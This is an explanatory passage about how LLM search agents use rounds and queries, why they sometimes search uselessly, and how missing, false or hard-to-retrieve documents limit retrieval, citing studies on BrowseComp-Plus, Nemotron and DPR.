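Search time depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of queries, since an agent can send several queries at once. On average, gpt-oss-120b took 31.8 rounds, three times as many as GLM 5.1's 10.6, but it sent only 1.6 times as many queries.

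An agent can even use up its whole search budget when it already has the passage containing the answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start of 51 runs. In 19 of them, it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned nothing.

### What more searching cannot mend

If no document contains the fact, repeated search can't find it, and a dense retriever will return passages anyway. But a long, fruitless search isn't good evidence that the fact is missing from the corpus. Every question in BrowseComp-Plus has its evidence in the corpus, yet in 48% to 64% of the runs that ended with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues' agents never retrieved a document containing the right one.

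False documents are a different problem, because the search appears to succeed. If a page names the wrong director of *Home Alone*, the next query will contain that name and return accurate passages about the wrong person. Another search may find a correct page, but the agent then has to decide which page to believe. If several sites have copied the error, the agent may find more support for the false claim than for the true one.

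Finally, the retriever may never return the passage about a certain entity. For DPR on birthplaces, the fault was mostly in the passage's vector, which rewriting the question doesn't change. Some question vector might still retrieve the passage, but an agent can submit only words, and the encoder may not turn any wording into such a vector. The agent then needs another way to find the passage. For Arve Furset, it could search for his exact name with BM25, or open a list of Norway's Eurovision songwriters and follow the link to his article.
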